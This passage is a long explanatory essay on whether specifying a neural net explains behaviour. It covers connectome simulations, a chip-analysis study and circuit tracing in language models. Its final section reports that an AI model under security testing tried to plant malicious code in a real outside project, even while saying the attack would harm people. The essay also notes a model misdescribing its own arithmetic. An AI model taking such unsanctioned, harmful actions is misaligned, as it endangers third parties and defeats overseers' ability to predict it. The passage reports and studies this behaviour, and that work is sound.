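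The 1943 argument fits this diagnosis well. It starts from the premise that activity in the net realizes every idea, which is close to the trivial doctrine, and concludes that a specification of the net would give psychologists all they could achieve, which sounds radical. The other premises don't justify the step from one to the other.

Several commentators thought the distinction too neat. *The nontrivial doctrine of cognitive neuroscience* (1999) argues that the trivial doctrine is not trivial, because it has serious consequences for the direction of research, and that the division between the two kinds of neuroscience is largely artificial. *The Churchlands' neuron doctrine* (1999) defends a middle position, in which some parts of psychology reduce to neurobiology and others may not. This seems more realistic than either extreme, and it allows different answers for, say, reflexes and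 grammar.

*A more substantive neuron doctrine* (1999) raises a question that matters more for the 1943 paper: whether "biological neuroscience" includes concepts such as computation and representation. McCulloch and Pitts described firings as propositions and nets as computing. If those concepts belong to biology, the radical doctrine is less radical than it sounds, because biologists may use much of what psychologists use. If they don't, McCulloch and Pitts's theory was not purely biological.

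### Von Neumann's argument

Von Neumann started from the 1943 theorems and reached a conclusion that neither McCulloch and Pitts nor their critics had considered. He summarized their result by saying that some finite net of formal neurons can produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. The converse is obvious, because a description of a net also describes what it does. So, in principle, a behaviour can be completely described if and only if a net can produce it. Von Neumann said that the theorem put an end to the common practice of describing a human ability exactly and then declaring that no mechanism could have it.

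His summary is slightly too strong. A short sentence can describe a device that reports whether every bracket in a row has a match, however long the row, but no finite net can do this. Still, a person receives only a finite number of inputs in a lifetime, and the claim is true for any finite stretch of behaviour.

Von Neumann then asked whether such a net would be small enough to fit in a head, and whether anyone could write the description. A single element of behaviour seems easy to describe, such as recognising a triangle with straight sides. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines, and triangles that consist only of shading. Each addition makes the description longer, and its boundaries remain vague. Recognising triangles is a small part of our ability to see that two shapes are alike, which is itself a small part of our ability to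 see analogies in general. He thought nobody could say whether a full description of visual analogy would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some altogether impractical number.

He concluded that the simplest way to say what a visual analogy is might be to describe the connections of the visual brain. A logical formula is a convenient summary of a simple net. But when a net is very complicated, it might itself be the shortest description of the ability, and any attempt to put that ability into words or logic would be longer and harder to handle. Logicians might then have to learn more from neurology than neurologists would from logic.

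After the lecture, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether it was a problem that one must first put the behaviour into words. Von Neumann replied that a purely descriptive account of what the nervous system outwardly does might take 10 or 20 years, which is more hopeful than his remarks about millions of volumes. One could then use the 1943 results to draw a net that did the same things. But he suspected that this net would be much larger than the real nervous system, and perhaps too large for the physical universe.

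A picture made of 300 black or white dots has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The standard construction uses one recogniser for each pattern on a list, so it could need more units than there are atoms. Von Neumann thought that drawing such a net would miss the real problem, which is to find a net that fits into a skull, runs on the energy a body can supply, and can grow under the control of genes.

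Mathematicians later made von Neumann's idea of a shortest description exact. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Some objects have no description shorter than themselves, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, too few to give each its own description. This proves that such objects exist, as von Neumann thought possible, but not that the visual brain is one of them.

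Genetics suggests that much of the brain's wiring can be described without listing every connection. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to list the brain's roughly hundred trillion synapses one by one, so the brain must grow according to much shorter rules, with experience supplying the rest. Von Neumann guessed that genes contain only "general pointers" and not a complete description of what they build. But knowing the rules by which a brain grows would not by itself provide a short account of how the grown brain recognises a triangle.

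If von Neumann was right that some abilities have no complete description shorter than a specification of the net, the 1943 claim would be true of those abilities. The specification would give psychologists all they could achieve, which is rather discouraging. They could still look for incomplete descriptions. A rule that predicts nine out of ten of the shapes people call triangles may fit on a single page, and psychologists have generally been content with such rules.

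## What complete wiring diagrams of animals have shown

In 1943 nobody had a complete wiring diagram of any animal's nervous system, so nobody could check what specifying a real net would contribute to psychology. Biologists now have several such diagrams, called connectomes. To make one, they cut a nervous system into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every fibre from slice to slice. The resulting list of neurons and the synapses between them is the closest record we have of a living creature to the specification McCulloch and Pitts described. It has different implications for three readings of their claim: that the net determines the mental facts, that it allows prediction, and that it explains the mind.

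### What a connectome leaves out

Even a complete connectome contains less than a specification in the 1943 sense.

| Needed to work out what a real net does next | Does a connectome record it? |
|---|---|
| The neurons, and which connect to which | yes |
| The strength of each connection | only the number of synapses |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | no, but software can often guess it from the images |
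| Each neuron's threshold and speed | no |
| Chemical signals that travel outside synapses | no |
| Which neurons are active now | no |
| How firing moves the body, and how movement changes the input | no |

Anyone simulating an animal from its wiring diagram has to make assumptions about what the diagram leaves out. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, calls the resulting simulation "a twin of the wiring", run under assumed dynamics in a single state.

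Some of the facts missing from a wiring diagram change from minute to minute. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and the small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, that alter how readily neurons respond. They can drift to cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. A hungry animal can therefore respond differently to the same food than a full animal with the same wiring.

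A simulated connectome that behaves unlike the animal counts against the idea that wiring alone determines behavior. McCulloch and Pitts did not hold that idea, because they specified thresholds as well as wiring. Signals that travel outside synapses are a bigger problem for them, because their nets have none.

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. Its usual form has 302 neurons, and biologists can find the same ones in every animal. John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a map of them in 1986, but nobody could work out the worm's behaviour from it, partly because the map had gaps. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), many connections in the ventral cord, which runs along the body, were still missing. Earlier attempts at a full diagram had assumed without justification that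 several reconstructed neurons were typical of others.

A more serious reason was that the images did not show which connections excite and which inhibit. The worm has thousands of connections, so the map fit an enormous number of different nets.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons could be activated with purple light and glowed more brightly when active. They held each worm still but awake, stimulated one neuron for a fraction of a second, watched the others, and moved on to another neuron 30 seconds later. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

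They then compared these responses with predictions from the anatomy. Their simulation set each connection's strength from the number of synapses and its sign from the genes active in the cells, and it included indirect routes. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more, but overall the predicted sizes fitted worse than guessing the average response for every pair. When they used a computer to choose the best strength and sign for every existing connection, the fit improved but remained poor.

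Part of the explanation is that neurons also signal outside synapses, by releasing neuropeptides and related chemicals. In mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals properly, fewer pairs of neurons showed a response, and the anatomical predictions were somewhat better. The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing connections, so in the simulation it had almost no influence on three types of cell. In normal worms all three responded strongly to RID, but in the mutants the responses shrank or vanished. The group found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses.

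The experiment was limited because the engineered worms crawled at less than a fifth of the normal speed and the simulation relied on guesses about timing. Neuropeptides may also matter more in a tiny worm than in a larger animal, because they have only a short way to drift. But some of the mismatch does not depend on any simulation, because many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no response.

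These results count against the claim that a wiring diagram allows prediction. They count less against a broader version of the 1943 claim, in which RID's chemical signals can be added to the list of connections. Randi and colleagues found that their measured map predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. A fuller account of which neurons affect which therefore improves prediction, but getting it requires stimulating living cells as well as tracing fibres.

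Modellers have begun to use the measured map in this way. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of the neurons that switch the worm between forward and backward movement, including a repeat of the stimulation experiment. Without a stimulus, the forward neurons settled at a higher level of activity than the reversal neurons, so the simulated worm was already biased toward moving forward.

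### One rhythm from many circuits

A small circuit in the lobster shows how loosely a list of connections can be related to behaviour. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls stomach movements, produces a rhythm in which three groups of cells fire in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated it with one model neuron for each group and seven synapses between them. They tried every combination of five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to overwhelming, and five or six versions of each neuron, for a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

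They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. All 15 fell within the natural range in 452,516 circuits, which included every possible combination of the model neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero, so a circuit could work without any one of those six, but the seventh synapse had to stay weak.

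Only 2.2 per cent of the circuits worked, so the combination of strengths mattered. Prinz and colleagues also showed circuits with identical synapses but different neurons. One fired in the normal order, another fired in the wrong order, and in a third, two of the three cells never fired.

This result supports McCulloch and Pitts's more modest claim that behaviour does not reveal the net, since nearly half a million nets produce the same behaviour. It also shows why a connectome is not yet a specification of the net, because the same connections can produce different rhythms if the cells differ. It counts against the claim that the net explains the behaviour, because a list of one lobster's synapse strengths would not show which of them could have been different without changing the behaviour. In the living animal, neuromodulators also make this circuit produce many different patterns.

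### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The best evidence for the 1943 claim comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila*. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons, nearly the whole central brain. They used leaky integrate-and-fire units, which are not much more complicated than formal neurons and fire when their voltage reaches 7 millivolts above rest.

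All the cells have the same threshold and the same rate of leakage. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, the only value the group was free to adjust. The group took the other constants from earlier work. To determine whether each connection excites or inhibits, it used software that predicts each neuron's transmitter, the chemical it releases at its synapses. A resting cell fires if about 160 excitatory synapses on it act at once. It is therefore roughly a formal neuron with a threshold of 160, except that the effect of its inputs fades over some tens of milliseconds and inhibition subtracts from excitation instead of blocking firing outright.

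The group mainly studied feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts part of the tube. In the simulation, activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 impulses per second made MN9 fire every time. After the group randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

For a harder test, the group engineered flies in which light switches on one type of neuron at a time. The simulation predicted that 11 of 106 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no such effect, 4 also made it extend. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but most types have no effect, so predicting "no" every time would have been right about 92. Finding 10 of the 14 types that work, with only one false positive, is more impressive. Of all 164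 predictions that the group could check, 91 per cent were right, or 84 per cent excluding this test.

Some of the simulation's predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited MN9, and when the researchers switched them on in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often in response to weak sugar.

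The simulation also worked for grooming. Touching a fly's antenna makes the fly clean it, and the simulation identified the types of neuron that earlier experiments had linked to this response. Two sets of touch neurons connect directly to one of these neurons, with 103 and 78 synapses. In the simulation, only the first set excited it strongly, and recordings confirmed this prediction. The synapse counts alone would not suggest such a difference, which probably arises because the second set also excites inhibitory neurons that act on the same cell.

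Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, traced the circuits that let a grooming fly aim its legs at the part of its head that has been touched. The circuits are arranged by position on the head, so their wiring gives evidence about their function.

The failures in Shiu and colleagues' study follow from what the connectome omits. Every simulated cell is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent cell has no effect, so the simulation missed a cell type that probably works by silencing an inhibitor. It also missed a type that seems to depend on neuropeptides.

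Even so, this is a success for the prediction reading, because a simple unit, one adjustable number and the wiring were enough to predict which cells take part in a reflex. However, the behaviours involve short paths from a sense organ to a muscle, and the group did not expect the exact firing rates to be right.

### Wiring plus a purpose

Another way to fill the gaps is to assume that the circuit does its job well. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took this approach with the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their network had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, all from anatomical data. Another 734 numbers were unknown: how quickly each type responds, its resting level, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. Without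 using any recordings from flies, the group adjusted these numbers by back-propagation until the network could estimate motion in clips from an animated film.

It then compared the trained networks with 26 published studies of real neurons. Physiologists already knew whether 32 types of neuron respond more strongly to light or dark, and the networks, taken together, predicted all 32 correctly. They also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones.

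Both the detailed wiring and the training were necessary. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the network predicted cells' preferences for light or dark well but their preferred directions of motion badly. Training did not help much if the network included only which cell types connect, without the detailed connections between cells.

The task supplied information that the connectome lacks, so the study shows that knowing what a circuit is for can make up for missing measurements. It does not show that a full specification is too little for prediction, because someone who could measure all 734 numbers in a fly would not need the task. Psychologists and physiologists who study behaviour can help explain what a circuit is for, which makes them more useful to the anatomist than McCulloch and Pitts's conclusion suggests.

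The 50 trained networks reached different solutions. In some, T4c cells preferred upward motion, as they do in real flies. In others these cells preferred downward motion, and in a third group they had no preference. The three groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so performance alone barely distinguished the networks that matched real flies from those with the opposite preference.

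### When wiring leaves the activity open

In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the general form of this problem. According to Dhawan's summary in *FlyHack* (2026), they found that connectivity alone often does not determine a network's activity, but connectivity combined with recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can.

The smallest case is a formal neuron x with one excitatory connection from a and one from b. If the diagram does not give x's threshold, x may be an OR unit or an AND unit. Observing whether x fires after only a has fired is enough to tell which it is, and then to predict everything x will do.

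Wiring still limits what a net can do. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, took all 64 ways of connecting three units and tried to train each on all 256 logical functions of three inputs. A few wirings could learn many of the functions, but most could learn almost none, even though training could adjust the connection strengths. Short loops helped most. These nets were artificial and not based on any animal's wiring, but they show how a wiring diagram can rule out many of the functions a net might compute without identifying the one it does compute.

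Dhawan tested how much this freedom matters in the 50 fly-vision networks. Silencing the output of T4 and T5 almost eliminated the tested response to motion in 40 networks, but not in the other 10. A search for a small set of cell types that could reproduce the cells' motion tuning succeeded in 25. The result of either test therefore depended on which network was examined, even though all 50 had the same wiring.

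Dhawan also tested the networks on visual illusions. Real flies turn when they see a certain motionless pattern of repeated light-to-dark gradients. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 of the 50 networks would signal the right direction whichever way the gradients ran, but none did. In another illusion, reversing the contrast of a moving pattern at each step reverses its apparent direction. Many of the networks showed this reversal, but so did ordinary artificial networks that had learned the same task without any fly wiring. Fly-like behaviour in a network is therefore weak evidence that the fly's wiring produced it.

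### A nervous system in a simulated body

Feeding reflexes need little more than a brain, but walking also needs the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. Two connectomes now include both. One comes from a female fly, and the other, published in September 2026, covers the complete nervous system of a male, with about 166,700 neurons. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran both connectomes in simulated bodies, using integrate-and-fire units like those of Shiu's group.

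Several responses worked without any help. Sugar made both simulated flies extend the proboscis. Pushing a leg joint made the leg's own sensors drive the muscles that resist the push. In the male, a dark disc growing on one side, like an approaching predator, strongly excited the neurons that trigger escape on that side.

To find out which details of the wiring matter, he compared the real networks with shuffled ones. The results for the feeding neuron MN9 were clear:

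| What the control shuffled | MN9's response to sugar |
|---|---|
| Each connection's target, across the whole nervous system | silent |
| Each target, within a broad class of neurons | silent |
| Each target, within a single cell type | as strong as in the real network, or nearly so |
| Synapse counts, among each neuron's own connections | silent or almost silent |

Feeding therefore depends on which types of cell connect and how strongly, but not on which individual cells within each type are connected. Most of the detail in the list of connections is irrelevant to this behaviour. This weakens the explanation reading but not the prediction reading, because a much shorter description by cell type would explain feeding equally well.

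The flies could not stand or walk. Their bodies sank to the height of a limp fly, and when all six legs touched the ground, the legs never coordinated and the fly tipped over. The wiring may still contain what walking needs. With integrate-and-fire units, the leg circuits produced a rhythm in at most 5 per cent of 4,320 runs. When Muñoz Arias ran the wiring with units whose activity varies smoothly, the circuits for about five of the six legs oscillated in the male, and those for three in the female. Most of this difference came from the choice of unit, which the connectome does not specify.

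To make the flies walk, he added an engineered controller that moved the legs in step, with the connectome supplying only the commands. The female walked at 11.1 millimetres per second with one type of simulated muscle or motor and at 4.6 with another. Walking speed therefore depends partly on the body and cannot be worked out from a description of the net alone. The resistance of the leg joints was less sensitive to changes in the body and persisted in all 20 versions of the male's body and 19 of the female's.

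### Who found the odour?

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, had reported something closer to purposeful behaviour a month earlier. They used the female connectome and kept Shiu's constants without tuning them. They first tested 15 pathways with known roles against criteria written down in advance, and seven passed. One of these activated the front legs for grooming and barely activated the other legs. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2 per cent of the receiving neuron's input.

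The connectome lacks gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, and this caused one failure in the simulation. In a real fly, the giant fibre triggers an escape jump through these junctions. The connectome contains only 13 ordinary synapses for this step, far too few to fire the jump neuron. The simulated jump worked once the group added a strong connection by hand.

Minnick and colleagues then put the network into a simulated body and had it search for sources of odour behind walls. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 sources. With a rewired network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections and their signs, it reached 18 per cent. When it repeated the same leg commands with its senses off, it reached 2 per cent. On its face, this strongly supports the claim that the wiring allows prediction.

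Muñoz Arias rebuilt a published odour-navigation system, apparently this one, and concluded that its success came from a hand-written rule. The network contributed a single number, its "valence", which indicates whether the odour is good or bad. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the rule makes the fly turn by an amount equal to the valence multiplied by the difference in odour between its left and right sides. If rewiring the network reduces the valence to zero, the fly stops turning and gets lost. This makes the real wiring seem essential for navigation, even though the rule does all the steering.

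Minnick and colleagues say that the output of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, scales the turn. They admit that stronger drive to the legs on one side turns their model fly the opposite way from a real one. When Muñoz Arias let steering neurons control the turns, an odour source 15 millimetres away steered neither of his flies. It is safest to conclude only that the wiring can help a fly judge whether a smell is worth approaching. It is still unknown whether the wiring can also guide the fly to the source.

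### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) warned about such simulations by building a deliberately absurd one. They connected the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. The worm's neurons received signals from the fly's senses. The group placed an artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and trained that network by trial and error to produce walking like a real fly's.

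It walked very realistically. As the group points out, we learn nothing about worms or flies from this, because the trained network had learned to turn whatever the worm's neurons did into steps. Reviewers at the journal eLife judged the evidence for this basic point solid, though they asked for further analyses and a better description of the method.

The sphinx undermines a common argument for the 1943 claim, that if a simulated animal moves realistically, its wiring must be responsible. If a trained part stands between the wiring and the muscles, the movement may come almost entirely from that part. The sphinx does not refute the claim itself on any reading, since nobody specified a real animal's net and then found that the net behaved differently from the animal.

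In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's connectome as the layout of a controller and trained the controller to move a fly's body. It learned several kinds of movement stably, and with less practice than controllers with other layouts. The layout may be good for learning to control a body, but the result does not show that real flies control their bodies in the same way, because training determined how the network used the connections.

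The same caution applies to the fly-brain demonstrations that spread online, which some people called "uploads". In the company demonstration that Muñoz Arias describes, a connectome of the brain alone steered a simulated fly through a few hand-picked descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. A brain-only connectome does not contain the leg's motor neurons, so it cannot have generated the pattern in which the six legs step. A connectome also does not record the cells' present activity or the true strength of their synapses, so it is not, as the word "upload" suggests, a copy of one particular fly, including what it had learned and was doing.

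### Fair and unfair controls

Many of these studies argue that wiring matters by showing that a shuffled network does worse. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, found that this comparison can mislead. Modellers often adjust the unknown properties of the cells until the real wiring works, then use the same settings for the shuffled wiring. The shuffled network may then do worse because the settings were not adjusted for it, rather than because its wiring is worse.

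Liu tested the effect on the fly-vision networks by rotating the whole pattern of connections by 180 degrees. With suitable settings, the rotated network can do almost as well as the original. But with the original's settings, its error rose by 32 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for wiring whose spatial pattern Liu had scrambled. The rotated wiring did worse than the scrambled wiring in this comparison for all 50 networks.

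When Liu simulated how flies learn about smells, the settings determined whether the measured wiring did better than a shuffled version. The measured wiring's accuracy was 0.09 higher even when Liu tuned each wiring separately, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only settings consistent with what physiologists know about the cells. The result depended on how large a share of the active cells belonged to one subtype of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells. Recordings put that share at about 44 per cent, and at that share the simulation with the measured wiring hardly learned, reaching the required level in 1 of 120 settings. Since real flies do learn, the simulation is presumably at fault, and it can't be used to judge the wiring either way.

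Other claims passed every test. A fly keeps track of its heading with a ring of neurons, in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns and stays in place in the dark. In Liu's simulations, the patch held steady in 42 per cent of 400 settings with the real wiring, and in none with the whole circuit rewired. The wiring helps explain how the fly keeps track of its heading, because the connections form a ring, which is a sensible way to store a direction.

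Some of Liu's doubt applies to Shiu's comparison between the real brain and the shuffled ones, because both used the same strength per synapse. It does not apply to the predictions that Shiu's group confirmed in living flies, which remain the strongest evidence.

### Finding the part that matters

A researcher with a working simulation still has to find out which neurons produce the behavior. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) examined a walking circuit that other researchers had cut down to 148 neurons. They removed neurons in many combinations and reran the simulator each time. The 148 neurons were enough to maintain the walking rhythm, but removing any one of the circuit's three interneurons, which link the incoming command to the motor neurons, destroyed it.

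"Three interneurons keep the rhythm going" is much closer to an explanation than a list of 166,700 cells is. The researchers needed the wiring to find it, which supports the view that a specification is excellent data. But they also had to decide what counted as walking and how much error to allow. The small circuit reportedly keeps the rhythm but no longer changes its pace with the strength of the command, so it explains only part of walking. When Mahdavi and colleagues changed only the task, their best circuits had 155 and 149 neurons. Of the 11 neurons in those circuits that the search could keep or discard, only 3 were in both.

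## What artificial networks show when every weight is known

Every simulated fly includes guesses about what its connectome leaves out. An artificial network needs no such guesses because its owners have its full specification, which is a file of numbers and a program for running them. They can read the activity of any unit at any moment, copy the whole network, change one weight and run it again. The 1943 claim should therefore be easier to test in artificial networks than in any animal.

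### Exact prediction

The prediction reading of the claim holds at once, because the owner can simply run the file on any input.

Given the preceding text, a language model's weights determine the probability of every possible next token, but they usually don't determine which token comes next, because the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had deliberately been given odd habits. They sampled 50 continuations from the same point in one answer, just after it had listed some law schools. The model went on to recommend calling the emergency number in 42 per cent of the samples and urged the user to vote in 56 per cent.

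The other qualification is rounding. A computer that keeps four digits gets 1.000 if it adds 0.0004 to 1 and then adds 0.0004 again, but 1.001 if it adds the two small numbers first. Machines that add in different orders can therefore get slightly different results from the same weights.

A bigger restriction is that running the network gives the answer for one input at a time. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of only twenty tokens, so nobody can check a claim like "This model never gives dangerous medical advice" by trying every text. To make such a claim with confidence, one would need to know something general about how the network works.

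### A chip that engineers already understand

Neuroscientists have methods for finding out how a system works from its parts and their activity. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried these methods on the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Their simulation of the chip was accurate enough to run the original Atari games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as an animal's behaviours.

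They chose a chip because electrical engineers know what a good explanation of one looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A student can learn all this without learning about any particular transistor.

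First they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. Each of these does some small job, such as part of an addition, that one game needs while starting and another does not. A neuroscientist who found a brain cell that mattered only for Donkey Kong might call it a Donkey Kong cell, but that name would be wrong for any of these transistors. The machine plays Donkey Kong because of the program in the cartridge, which is not part of the chip's wiring.

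The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

| Method | What it found in the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | several "types" of transistor | there is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few transistors strongly tuned to brightness | the five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
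| Averaging activity over a region | rhythms that differ between regions | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | in Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers | the accumulator does influence the registers |
| Summarising all the activity with a few signals | the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

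Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors. Neurons are noisy and slow, they work in parallel, and each has far more inputs than a transistor. Evolution also produces different designs from those of a small team of engineers. But they argue that most of these differences should have made the chip easier to understand, because it has one kind of part, few modules and no randomness, and experimenters can access all of it.

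This reply is good for the correlations and the wiring analysis but weaker for the lesions. Nearly half of the chip's transistors are indispensable, whereas a large brain loses single cells without obvious harm, and physiologists usually study damage to whole regions. Jonas and Kording, who simulated only the games starting up, say that removing a larger component, such as the graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, and that they would have learned more from lesions if the processor had been repeating a single operation.

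The experiment shows that complete data and standard methods were not enough to explain the chip. It does not show that the wiring lacks an explanation, since the simulation was built from the wiring and an engineer who knew what to look for could find the adder in it.

### Tracing one computation in a language model

No one designed the hidden units of a trained network, so there is no designer to ask what they do. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to reconstruct some of the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

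*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers train a second network to imitate most of the first, using features in place of the original units. The version for Haiku has 30 million features. On any one text, each feature adds up weighted signals from earlier features and stays at zero unless the total passes a threshold. It loosely resembles the formal neuron, though its output is graded. An earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The researchers draw these contributions as a graph, delete the minor ones, and manually group features with similar meanings.

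In one example the model had to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly produced "Austin". The graph suggested these steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming some capital city.
3. Both groups together activate features that favour the word "Austin".

A shortcut ran alongside, straight from Dallas to Austin, as if the model had also memorised the pair.

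A graph of the imitation is only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the activity in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so this is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step representing the state.

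To add 36 and 59, the model used one group of features to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to calculate from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the schoolbook explanation, which the model had learned separately from how to add. McCulloch and Pitts extended their conclusion to introspective psychology, and in this case examining the net showed that an introspective report was wrong.

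The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was also active just before the year in a scientific citation, a use that no arithmetic test would have revealed. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the last digit of that year. When the group replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

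### How much the tracing explains

These are the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The companion paper gives several measures of how close the imitation comes:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the imitation's top choice for the next token matches the original's, in a small 18-layer model | 50 per cent |
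| Error in reproducing the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7 per cent |
| Share of the influence from input to output that runs entirely through features, in a representative graph | 61 per cent |
| Rank correlation between the predicted influence of one feature on another and the measured effect of removing the first | 0.72 |

The first figure slightly understates how well the imitation matches the original, because the test left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. But a matching output does not prove that the imitation reached it in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the imitation and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer.

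The method also treats the model's attention patterns as given, even when they are what needs explaining. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features marking the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model had picked out 1945.

The features can also be too narrow to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve. So a researcher who wants to say "the model is about to write 'during'" has to group several features together and supply that label.

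Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is "massive complexity", and suspect that a faithful description would need an overwhelmingly large graph. This resembles von Neumann's suggestion that a net may be the shortest description of its own abilities. But a poor choice of features would also make the graph large, so it is too early to say that he was right about these models.

### Learning a model's dispositions by experiment

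In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 test runs.

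Everyone wanted to know why it had happened and whether it would happen again. Anthropic had the model's weights, which, together with the input text, determined how likely each action was. But no entry in the weights file is labeled as a tendency to attack strangers, so the investigators ran experiments.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's investigation. Models on long tasks regularly continue from a summary of their earlier work. The group took such a summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would be harmful and out of bounds.

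With about four additions, the model began to answer more often than not that it would be, but even with 16 it still attacked in every run the group observed. When the group also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models the group compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Anyone relying on the models' answers would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

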